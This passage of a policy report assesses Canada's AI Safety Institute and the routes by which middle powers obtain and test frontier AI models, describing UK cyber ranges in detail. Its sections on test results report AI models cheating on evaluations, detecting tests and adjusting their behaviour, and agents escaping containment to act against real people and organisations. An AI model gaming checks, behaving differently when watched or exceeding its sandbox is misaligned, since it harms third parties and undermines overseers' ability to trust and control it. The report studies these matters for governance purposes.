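# Canada's AI Safety Institute and how middle powers decide whether to test frontier AI models themselves

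## What does a government do when it tests a frontier AI model?

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, launched in November 2024, is a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is one of several government-backed AI safety institutes, which study advanced AI and often test it, usually without the power to block a release. The companies that build the most capable models are headquartered in the United States and China, so a government elsewhere that wants to know what a new model can do must test it or rely on someone who has. It remains an open question how much testing Canada should do itself and how much it should rely on partners such as the United Kingdom for, and comparable countries face the same question.

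Much of the public record of such testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute), which publishes as AISI. Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It often gets access to models before their launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The standard rises as models improve, so a law that needs a fixed threshold has to use a proxy for capability. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the amount of training computation and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

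An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer makes the model generally available.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a government can test it without permission. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why such a model's safeguards are also weaker. The developer no longer controls access, so it cannot monitor every user, filter every answer or ban anyone for good, and people who have the parameters can often undo the training that makes the model refuse. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, so a government needs the developer's cooperation to test the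 model early or with its safeguards off.

The term "middle power" comes from international relations, where scholars dispute its meaning. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use it more narrowly for a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier AI developer but still influences how people deploy, buy and regulate the models, whether as a large market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international negotiations. They count a country as hosting a frontier developer if any company headquartered there had crossed California's training-compute threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published estimates.

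Canada and France are borderline cases under this test. Each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France. Both companies fall below the threshold, but one large enough training run by either would take its country out of the group.

The UK is also among the twenty, although Google DeepMind works from London, probably because the headquarters test assigns DeepMind to its American parent company, Alphabet. The UK differs from most of the others on testing, since its institute had begun pre-release testing by February 2024, and for Canada it is more a supplier of test results than a peer.

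Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its own findings. A testing body produces information, and the value of that information depends on how much a test result can prove.

### One test from start to finish

The UK institute's best-known cyber test is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. Specialists first build a network of about 20 machines in four sections, then plant weaknesses that create a route from the entry point to sensitive data in a protected internal database. Reaching the data takes 32 steps, including scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving between machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

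A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to an agent program (a "scaffold") that carries out the model's commands and sends back the results so the model can choose its next step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the setup for this range, in which the agent has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. When the record of the agent's work grows too long for the model to handle, the program condenses it. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so the testers can still score an attempt that stops halfway.

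Two important decisions in setting up a test are how to contain the model and whether to switch off the developer's safeguards. In an exercise that put seven models through 122 runs on two ranges, AISI ran the agents inside virtual machines to separate them from the rest of its systems, but left internet access on to match what a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the safeguards, because a filter that blocks an attack hides whether the model could have carried it out.

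In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the US developer Anthropic. The model was the first to finish the range, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

GPT-5.5, from the US developer OpenAI, was the second model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that it finished three times in ten. By then the institute had also received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six times in ten. The two scores for Mythos Preview are easy to confuse because they belong to different models with the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal version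 from a much stronger one that Anthropic released to participants in a restricted programme, and notes that some published comparisons used the early one.

By July, more than a few leading models could complete the range. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models had solved it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. (CAISI here is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the US centre for short, not the Canadian institute with the same initials.) The assessment added Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with its weights due for public release days later. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5.

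The UK institute had expected to need harder tests, so it spent five months designing, building and securing one called "Zero Energy". It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network has endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for signs of attack) and other modern controls, and nobody planted a route through it. The institute published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two Astra models were the first to solve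 the institute's hardest test, and because they succeeded in every completed run, the test had no room left to measure improvement in later models.

### What a result proves

A completed run comes close to proving that a model can take over the simulated network without help, whatever it scores on other tests. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody has given it access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because "The Last Ones" has no defenders on duty and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

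Testers need to check even successful runs, because a model may reach the goal in a way they did not mean to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Zero Energy had a different problem, a configuration error that let both Astra models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The runs therefore measured what an attacker can do from inside the network, but not whether the models could have broken in from outside.

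The Zero Energy result does not give the probability that an attack on a given company would succeed. The institute ran the simulation with the models' safeguards off and with nobody responding to the attack. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points are fair, but the first suggests that the result may overstate the risk to real organisations, and the second that it may understate it.

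A model's failure on a test proves much less than its success, most often because the test limited how much computing the model could use. For its shorter cyber tasks, the UK institute caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep scores comparable over time. Six of those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time and fell short on the last, but AISI found that without the cap it solved that one on every attempt too. The capped score alone would have understated what the model could do. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens.

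Weak prompting or a simple scaffold can hide ability in the same way, and a model can also get stuck on something the test isn't meant to measure. In April, Mythos Preview failed at "Cooling Tower", a range about attacks on industrial control systems. It stalled in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the institute learned little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A month later the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled on "The Last Ones", AISI could not tell from the record of steps whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

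Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a 20% success rate would fail all ten about 11% of the time. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Because these estimates overlap so much, the two tallies for Mythos Preview would not by themselves establish that the newer version was better. That conclusion depends on other evidence, such as the range that only the newer version finished.

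The hardest problem to fix is a model that recognises the test. If it chose to hide an ability, it would get the same score as a model without that ability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) states that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. The paper relies on other researchers' work for this, and it is not evidence that any model held back on "The Last Ones". But test environments can contain clues that a model could use to identify them. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, on the institute's own research platform had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator, despite the institute's countermeasures.

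A government can generally rely on a partner's finding that a model can do something dangerous, provided that the testers checked how the model did it. A finding of no dangerous ability is less reliable, though it is the one that a government without its own testers would most like to borrow. The testers may have missed an ability because they didn't search hard enough, and a government abroad may not be able to judge their effort.

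### Four levels of testing capacity

Countries can take part in this work to different degrees. The scale below is specific to this report and is not an official classification. A country may be at different levels in different fields.

| Level | Access | Staff | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading others' results | Published reports, plus whatever partners share in confidence | A few specialists who can judge how a test was set up | Ordinary office computing |
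| Joint testing | Models on public sale, open-weight models, or access that a partner arranges | A small team able to run a common test and compare results | Shared test software and a budget for running models |
| Specialised testing | The same, plus a developer's consent where the test needs safeguards off | Experts in the chosen field and engineers who can build tests | An isolated test environment for that field |
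| Full pre-release testing | Unreleased models, with safeguards off, early enough for the findings to matter | Standing teams in several fields | Secure environments, large computing budgets and close monitoring |

Reading others' results takes skill, because the reader has to find out which version of the model the testers had, how many tokens they let it use and whether the safeguards were on. Someone who has never run an evaluation may not know to ask, so even a country that plans to rely on its partners has some reason to do a little testing itself.

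Taking part in joint tests has become easier. In April 2024 the UK institute released its test software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so a newcomer does not have to write its own. An international joint exercise in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Strong institutes also test jointly, as the British and American work on Kimi K3 shows, so taking part in a joint test is weak evidence of what a country could do alone.

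Moving up to specialised testing depends mostly on people. Running a test can be cheap. According to AISI, a full 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Building a test takes more time and expertise. The UK institute needed five months to build the Zero Energy range, along with help from the US security company SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. The Jakarta Post quotes the institute as saying the range was then "solved the first time we used it". A country that specialises has to expect to rebuild its tests as models improve, so a single grant to build one good test would not keep it at this level for long.

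Full pre-release testing is broader and requires more secrecy. By May 2024 the UK institute was already testing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, for the ability to act as agents and for the strength of their safeguards. Access to unreleased models depends mainly on agreements with their developers. An institute that does this testing must protect what it receives, and must also protect other people from the models it tests. In July 2026 the UK institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events in ten runs. In October the institute described the security changes it had made since, and said that work remained. It ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

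## What has Canada built, and how much frontier testing does it do?

Britain and the United States announced AI testing bodies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In an interview there, François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, said he was interested in a Canadian version. The federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million (Canadian dollars) for one, as Hemmadi reports in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024). That was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, which also paid for computing infrastructure and programmes to help businesses adopt AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).

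Champagne launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, with the C$50 million spread over five years. The launch came days before the first meeting of the Network, the international group of government AI institutes that Canada helped to found. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) cited misuse risks such as disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as a reason for creating the institute. Champagne also argued that people who trust AI will use it, and that wider use will raise productivity.

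The economic argument has stayed prominent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which prepared the minister for questions in Parliament, again links safety to public trust and trust to adoption. It also gives a reason closer to frontier testing, that nobody fully understands what AI systems can do and that those abilities keep changing. The two reasons lead to different work. An institute trying to reassure the public has good reason to study deepfakes and chatbots, which Canadians already encounter every day, but finding out what the next model can do requires cyber ranges and early access to models.

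When the institute launched, its mandate included testing models, but a senior official told Hemmadi that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to seek access before release. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists technical evaluation of advanced models first among the institute's three core activities. Neither the 2025 briefing note nor the institute's own website mentions pre-release testing.

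The government also expected the institute to work alongside the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill was stuck in a parliamentary committee when the institute opened and later died without a final vote. The 2026 budget proposes no successor, according to *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. So if the institute found something dangerous in a model, Canada would have no general AI law under which to act.

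### An office, a research funder and a laboratory

Three organisations share the institute's work. A dedicated office in the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that already ran much of the national AI strategy, funds projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government requests.

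CIFAR receives C$27 million. If that comes out of the original C$50 million, as the launch reports imply, the office and the National Research Council have C$23 million to share, or C$4.6 million a year. Part of CIFAR's money subsidises the hiring of staff scientists at the three national AI institutes, which are Mila (Montréal), the Vector Institute (Toronto) and Amii (Edmonton).

Academics have a large say in what the institute studies. Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto direct the CIFAR programme. CIFAR set up a research council to guide the programme, with members from the National Research Council and the three AI institutes. It used the international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as its first roadmap. Bengio also chairs a government advisory group, created in February 2025, that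 helps the institute set its priorities (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists its members).

Canada has many AI researchers and the money was modest, so paying people who already had laboratories and students was a sensible way to start quickly, and work got under way within months. This approach suits frontier testing less well, because frontier testing means running much the same tests on each new model, often within days, and keeping some of the results secret. Academics on grants need new findings to publish, so they have little reason to do such work.

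### What the institute has paid for

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the CIFAR programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, an average of C$200,000 each. Ten received Catalyst grants, announced in June, for risky ideas that could have large benefits. The other two are longer collaborations called Solution Networks, launched in November. One is on AI-generated evidence in the courts and the other on models that work less well for speakers of minority dialects.

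Several projects build tools for the public. The CIPHER project is developing a system to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, with people checking the system's output. Mila's AI Safety Studio studies companion chatbots and designs protections for vulnerable users. Amii spent much of the year building a team and finding partners for a new safety programme (Lefaivre Škopac, *Amii Trust & Safety*, 2026).

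The project nearest to frontier testing is a study by the Vector Institute, which is separate from Canada's AI Safety Institute. Vector's researchers assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models, with high-stakes uses in mind. The results are useful to a hospital or bank choosing a product, but they don't show whether a model could break into the hospital's network.

At the launch, Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the programme would study immediate problems such as bias and AI-generated disinformation because "we need to be working on them urgently". She added that the institute "can't ignore" the possibility that AI threatens human existence. The 2025 awards mostly fund work on the immediate problems.

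On the government's side, the institute had started 13 directed projects by about the end of 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes their subjects only in outline, including deepfake detection, the safe automation of robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and the development of benchmarks and evaluations. The work on agents and on benchmarks and evaluations could lead to frontier testing. But the projects' budgets and staff are unknown, so their number reveals little about capacity, and developing a benchmark is a much earlier step than producing a result on a named model.

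The institute's most visible work abroad is on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio or video. It and Australia lead the Network's research on the subject, and the Network published their research agenda in July 2025. The institute has also taken part in the Network's joint tests and put C$1 million into a British-led fund for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

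The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has published little of its own work. Its website carried its first blog post on 8 July 2026, almost twenty months after the institute's launch. The post gives advice on what information evaluators should share so that others can understand and trust their results, a good subject for a country that relies on its partners' results. In July the website listed no evaluation of a frontier model by the institute itself, and a web search found none elsewhere. The institute may have done evaluations that it hasn't published, and it may have shared some with partners in confidence.

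### The agreement with Cohere

Cohere, the Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses, is the developer closest to the institute. In June 2025 it announced partnerships with the Canadian and British governments that included research with the institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. In August it signed a further memorandum of understanding with two Canadian ministers, which BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* describes as non-binding and mainly about using Cohere's tools in the public service.

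In the department's briefing note, officials linked the memorandum more closely to safety, citing it as an example of the institute's partnerships with industry on "AI safety research and testing". Both descriptions could be fair. The institute's website has no results from any tests of Cohere's models.

The agreement could still give the institute's staff practice in working with a Canadian developer's engineers and negotiating what to publish. But it doesn't solve the access problem, because Cohere isn't a frontier developer. Even full access to its models wouldn't let the institute examine the most capable ones.

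The government's other interests in Cohere complicate any test of its models. Public servants use them, and the government plans to buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in the company, according to Gowling WLG. An institute inside the industry department would then be testing a company that the government partly owns and presents as a national champion. There's no evidence that this has influenced any result, but a favourable result would be more credible abroad if a foreign institute had reproduced it.

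### The review of OpenAI's protocols

The institute's best-known dealings with a frontier developer followed a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, OpenAI explained that an automated system had flagged the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether to refer it to the police. The company did not alert the police, and she evaded the ban by opening a second account.

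Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March. Altman agreed to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and to refer users in distress to local services. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said OpenAI would also apply its new, stricter rules to accounts it had flagged earlier, but the company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI was also to report on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders and people who repeatedly broke its rules.

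Accounts of what the institute was supposed to do differ. Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* quotes Solomon as saying he would ask it to "examine OpenAI's model" and advise his office. BetaKit understood that the institute would examine OpenAI's promised report. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* describes the task as an assessment of the company's new safety protocols. The minister's word "model" could mean the language model behind ChatGPT or the company's way of handling dangerous users.

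Later events make the second reading look more likely. On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). He promised that "we will get accountability". He didn't say that the institute had tested a model or the software that flags accounts, and the news reports don't explain what the access involved.

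Several searches have found no published report since. The institute may have given one to the minister privately, which would fit the original request for advice to his office. Without a published report, outsiders can't tell what the institute looked at or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

The review is therefore weak evidence of an ability to test models. The central question at Tumbler Ridge was when a company should report a user to the police, and the government would have learned little about that from testing what the model can do. Examining the company's rules and its handling of past cases was more relevant, and closer to an audit. The episode does show that a government without a frontier developer can sometimes get information from one. But the public was intensely angry, and the minister was openly threatening legislation. The institute can't count on such pressure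 every time a new model comes out.

### The money announced in 2026

On 4 June 2026 the government published a new national strategy, "AI for All". The Prime Minister announced that it would expand the institute's ability "to conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". His announcement gave no funding figure, but *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports C$50 million. The law firm Blakes gives the same sum and says it is for technical research, model evaluations and monitoring new risks.

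This is probably new money. Blakes describes it as an investment to expand the institute, and McLauchlan counts it among more than C$200 million in commitments to Canada's AI institutes. But the amount is exactly what the 2024 budget promised, and none of these accounts states that it comes on top of the earlier sum. They also don't say how many years the money covers. If the government spends it over five years, it will add C$10 million a year and double the institute's average budget while the two periods overlap. The government described the whole strategy as a five-year programme, but this item could cover a different period.

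The word "transparent" could matter most. An evaluation that nobody outside government can read does little for public trust, which is one of the institute's stated purposes. If the institute published its methods along with its results, other countries could also judge how far to rely on the results. No such evaluation has come to light in the six months since.

The rest of the strategy's safety programme is mostly about consumers. It includes new privacy and online safety laws, watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated content, and a "Canadian Trusted AI Certification" for products. Someone would have to test those products, though Blakes found it unclear whether the government had prepared any legislation for certification. Certifying a medical scheduling assistant requires different staff from testing whether a model can attack a network, so the institute could grow considerably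 without doing more frontier testing.

The budget of 5 November 2026 gave larger sums to other bodies. Gowling WLG's summary mentions no new money for the institute, although it could have left out a small item. It lists C$176.3 million for a commission to enforce the planned online safety and privacy laws. One of the bills would require AI chatbot services to assess and reduce the risks of harmful content, so the commission would have the power to make companies act on at least those risks. The budget also raises the idea of an international body to assess advanced models, perhaps called a Technology Stability Board.

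| Federal commitment | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The Canadian institute, 2024 budget | C$50 million | Five years |
| The Canadian institute, "AI for All", June 2026 | C$50 million | Unclear |
| The Canadian institute, cyber defence research, December 2026 | C$2 million | Unclear |
| LawZero, a Montréal organisation developing safe and trustworthy AI | C$150 million, plus €100 million from Germany | Unclear |
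| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | C$176.3 million | Five years, then C$29.3 million a year |
| Stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Unclear |

The LawZero grant is three times the size of the institute's June commitment, and it goes to an organisation that tries to build safer AI. A government that values safety research can reasonably prefer funding that work to testing other people's models. The table also shows that a lack of money for AI safety doesn't explain the institute's size.

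The most recent addition is C$2 million for research on cyber defence. The money is for developing new defences, understanding attacks that use AI, making AI agents more secure and detecting threats earlier. Solomon announced the funding on 3 December, days after the government disclosed an apparent attack on its own systems. Global News (2026) reports that the attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system.

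Some of that knowledge would carry over to testing, because a team that studies how agents attack networks learns what a realistic cyber range should contain. But Solomon presented the money as support for defence and did not announce a range or a programme to test new models. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, would be an obvious partner for such a programme, as the National Cyber Security Centre is for the UK institute.

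### Where Canada stands on the four levels

On the public evidence, the Canadian institute works at the level of joint testing. It has contributed to the Network's multilingual exercises in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, which required speakers of those languages and the ability to run a shared method, but not early access to a model. Its blog post on evaluation reports suggests that its staff know what to look for in other people's results.

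The institute comes closest to specialised testing in synthetic content. It has a leading role in the Network's work on the subject, has directed work on deepfake detection, and funds related academic research. To qualify as a specialised tester, it would need to move from studying fake content to regularly testing how leading models produce it. For instance, it could measure how easily each new model convincingly imitates a real person's voice and whether the model's safeguards prevent this. Developers sell many such models to the public, so most of this work wouldn't require privileged access. The institute has published no such series of tests so far.

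No public evidence shows Canada doing full pre-release testing. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, Solomon met the company and described "constructive, ongoing discussions", but Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026) does not report that Canada received access. In October, Canada and the UK described their renewed partnership as combining Canada's research strengths with the UK's testing expertise, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). That fairly describes the current division of labour. The two governments promised only to explore coordinated evaluations.

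Secret testing could change this placement. A government might test a model for national security reasons and publish nothing, but agencies other than the institute would run those tests. Tests the public never hears about would also do little to build public trust, which is part of the institute's purpose.

### Is it large enough and independent enough?

Supporters have mostly defended the institute as a way to use Canada's existing strengths. Bengio said at the launch that it would help the country's research community steer AI wisely. The technology lawyer Carole Piovesan also credited the government with building on existing strengths, and Strome expected the institute to inform policy at home and abroad, according to BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*. On this view, a small central office is an advantage because it leaves most of the money for research.

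The argument is convincing for research but weaker for testing. Twelve projects at about C$200,000 each can produce 12 useful papers, but they don't create a team that can test a new model in the week it is released. For that, the government would have to pay for permanent staff, whether in the industry department or at the National Research Council. The present budget looks more reasonable if the government doesn't want such a team, and the institute's published work should then be judged as research.

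Industry also had reasons to want a modest role for the institute. Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of global government affairs, told Hemmadi before the launch that it should concentrate on "real-world risk and applications". Testing takes start-ups time and money, she argued, so they would be more willing to take part if the tests covered what their customers worry about, such as privacy, security and bias. She also wanted governments to recognise each other's assessments. Her point about cost is a good one for small companies, but it applies less to OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford testing and whose models pose larger risks, so it shouldn't decide how Canada deals with them.

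The institute's place in government could compromise its independence, because it sits in the industry department and answers to a minister who is also responsible for spreading the use of AI. The strategy aims to raise adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. A finding that a popular model is unsafe would work against that target, and publishing it might be unwelcome. The CIFAR programme is better protected. Davidson describes it as independent, and its researchers can publish in their own names, but they don't run the government's dealings with developers.

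Closeness to a minister also has an advantage. Solomon could get OpenAI's chief executive on a call within weeks of the shooting and ask for access on the institute's behalf, while an arm's-length body with no legal powers might have waited much longer. The government could keep that advantage and still remove much of the doubt by committing in advance to publish the institute's findings, withholding only security-sensitive details. The OpenAI report would have been a good one to publish first.

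## How does a government get a model to test?

A government without a frontier developer of its own can get a model to test in five ways. It can use the public product, download an open-weight model, make a voluntary agreement with a developer, join a programme that lets defenders use a restricted model early, or require access by law.

| Route | When the tester gets the model | What the tester gets | Who can end the access |
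|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Launch day | The same product as any customer, with safeguards on | The developer or its home government |
| Open weights | The day the weights come out | A copy to keep, with safeguards the tester can often remove | Nobody, once the tester has a copy |
| Voluntary agreement | Before release, sometimes by weeks | Often a version with reduced safeguards, and contact with the developer's staff | The developer or its home government |
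| Cyber-defence programme | While the developer still withholds the model from the public | A restricted model for finding flaws in the member's own systems | The developer or its home government |
| Legal power | Usually after release | Whatever access the law allows the regulator to demand | The legislature, or a developer that leaves the market |

### Public products and open weights

Buying access is the simplest route, since an institute needs little more than an account. It can start testing on launch day but no earlier, and only with the model's safeguards on. That works for studying how well the safeguards hold up, but it is a poor way to find out what the model could do without them. A tester who keeps trying to make a model break into networks may also look like a criminal to the developer's monitoring staff, who can close the account.

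Some Canadian researchers will get this kind of access free. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* that in July Anthropic promised C$10 million, including credits for its Claude models, to universities, hospitals and the three national AI institutes. The money is for research into "beneficial and responsible applications of AI", which need not include testing models for dangers. Researchers who depend on a developer's credits also have a reason to avoid upsetting that developer.

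If a developer releases a model's weights, a government with enough computing power can download and run the model, and repeat a test as often as it likes. The developer cannot see the tests or recall the copy. Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July.

The drawback is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) illustrates the gap with the British and American assessment of Kimi K3. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20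 of the 41 flaws. An institute that tested only open-weight models would have had no direct evidence that AI could do this.

Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that China might restrict future releases, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. Testers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

### Voluntary agreements with developers

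Most pre-release testing depends on agreements that the developer is free to refuse. The US centre has the widest set, covering five developers. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre.

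Under these agreements, the centre can test models before and after their public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST also describes information-sharing and joint research, so testers can learn things about a model that they could not learn by prompting it.

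NIST's announcement doesn't give a minimum testing period. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, gives only a maximum. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could use the framework to give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first limited release, and the public might not get the model until much later. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing that draft because he feared the United States would lose its lead, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

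The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, identifies using a classified test of cyber ability. Nothing in the order may be read as requiring a licence for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless finds that it sets up a significant system, with secret benchmarks and a review period managed by the government. The US centre has only a secondary role in this system. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

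For other governments, the important clause may be the one under which developers and the US government together choose which trusted partners get a covered model early. The order doesn't mention allied governments or their institutes. If the framework works as written, a Canadian or British tester who wants such a model before release may need the US government's agreement as well as the developer's.

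A developer can also suspend testing for everyone. According to a post of 31 August, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models in July 2026 after Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed and, in some cases, broke into outside organisations' systems. It later resumed the evaluations. The halt seems reasonable, since the tests had harmed third parties, but an institute that planned cyber tests of a new Claude model that month had to wait, however good its own containment was.

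### Membership of a cyber-defence programme

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders a head start. The company judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. In April 2026 it instead offered the model to the American and British governments and about 50 companies and organisations, most of them American, to find and fix flaws in important software. By June, members had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic expected other developers to make equally powerful models widely available within six to 12 months.

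On 2 June it expanded the programme to about 200 organisations, adding 150 in more than 15 countries. It wanted more members from industries such as power, water and health care, and more suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. According to Information Age, the newcomers reportedly included Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, along with NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

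Glasswing membership gives a government access to a model that the public can't use, sometimes with looser safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the later Mythos 5.1, which only Glasswing members can use, as having relaxed safeguards. But members join to test their own systems with the model. A cyber agency that uses Mythos to test a government payroll system learns which flaws the model can find there, but not how the model compares with its predecessor or whether it could complete all 32 steps of an attack on a cyber range. An agency could also test for those things if its membership terms allowed it, but it's unclear whether they do, or whether it could publish the results.

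### The EU's power to demand a model

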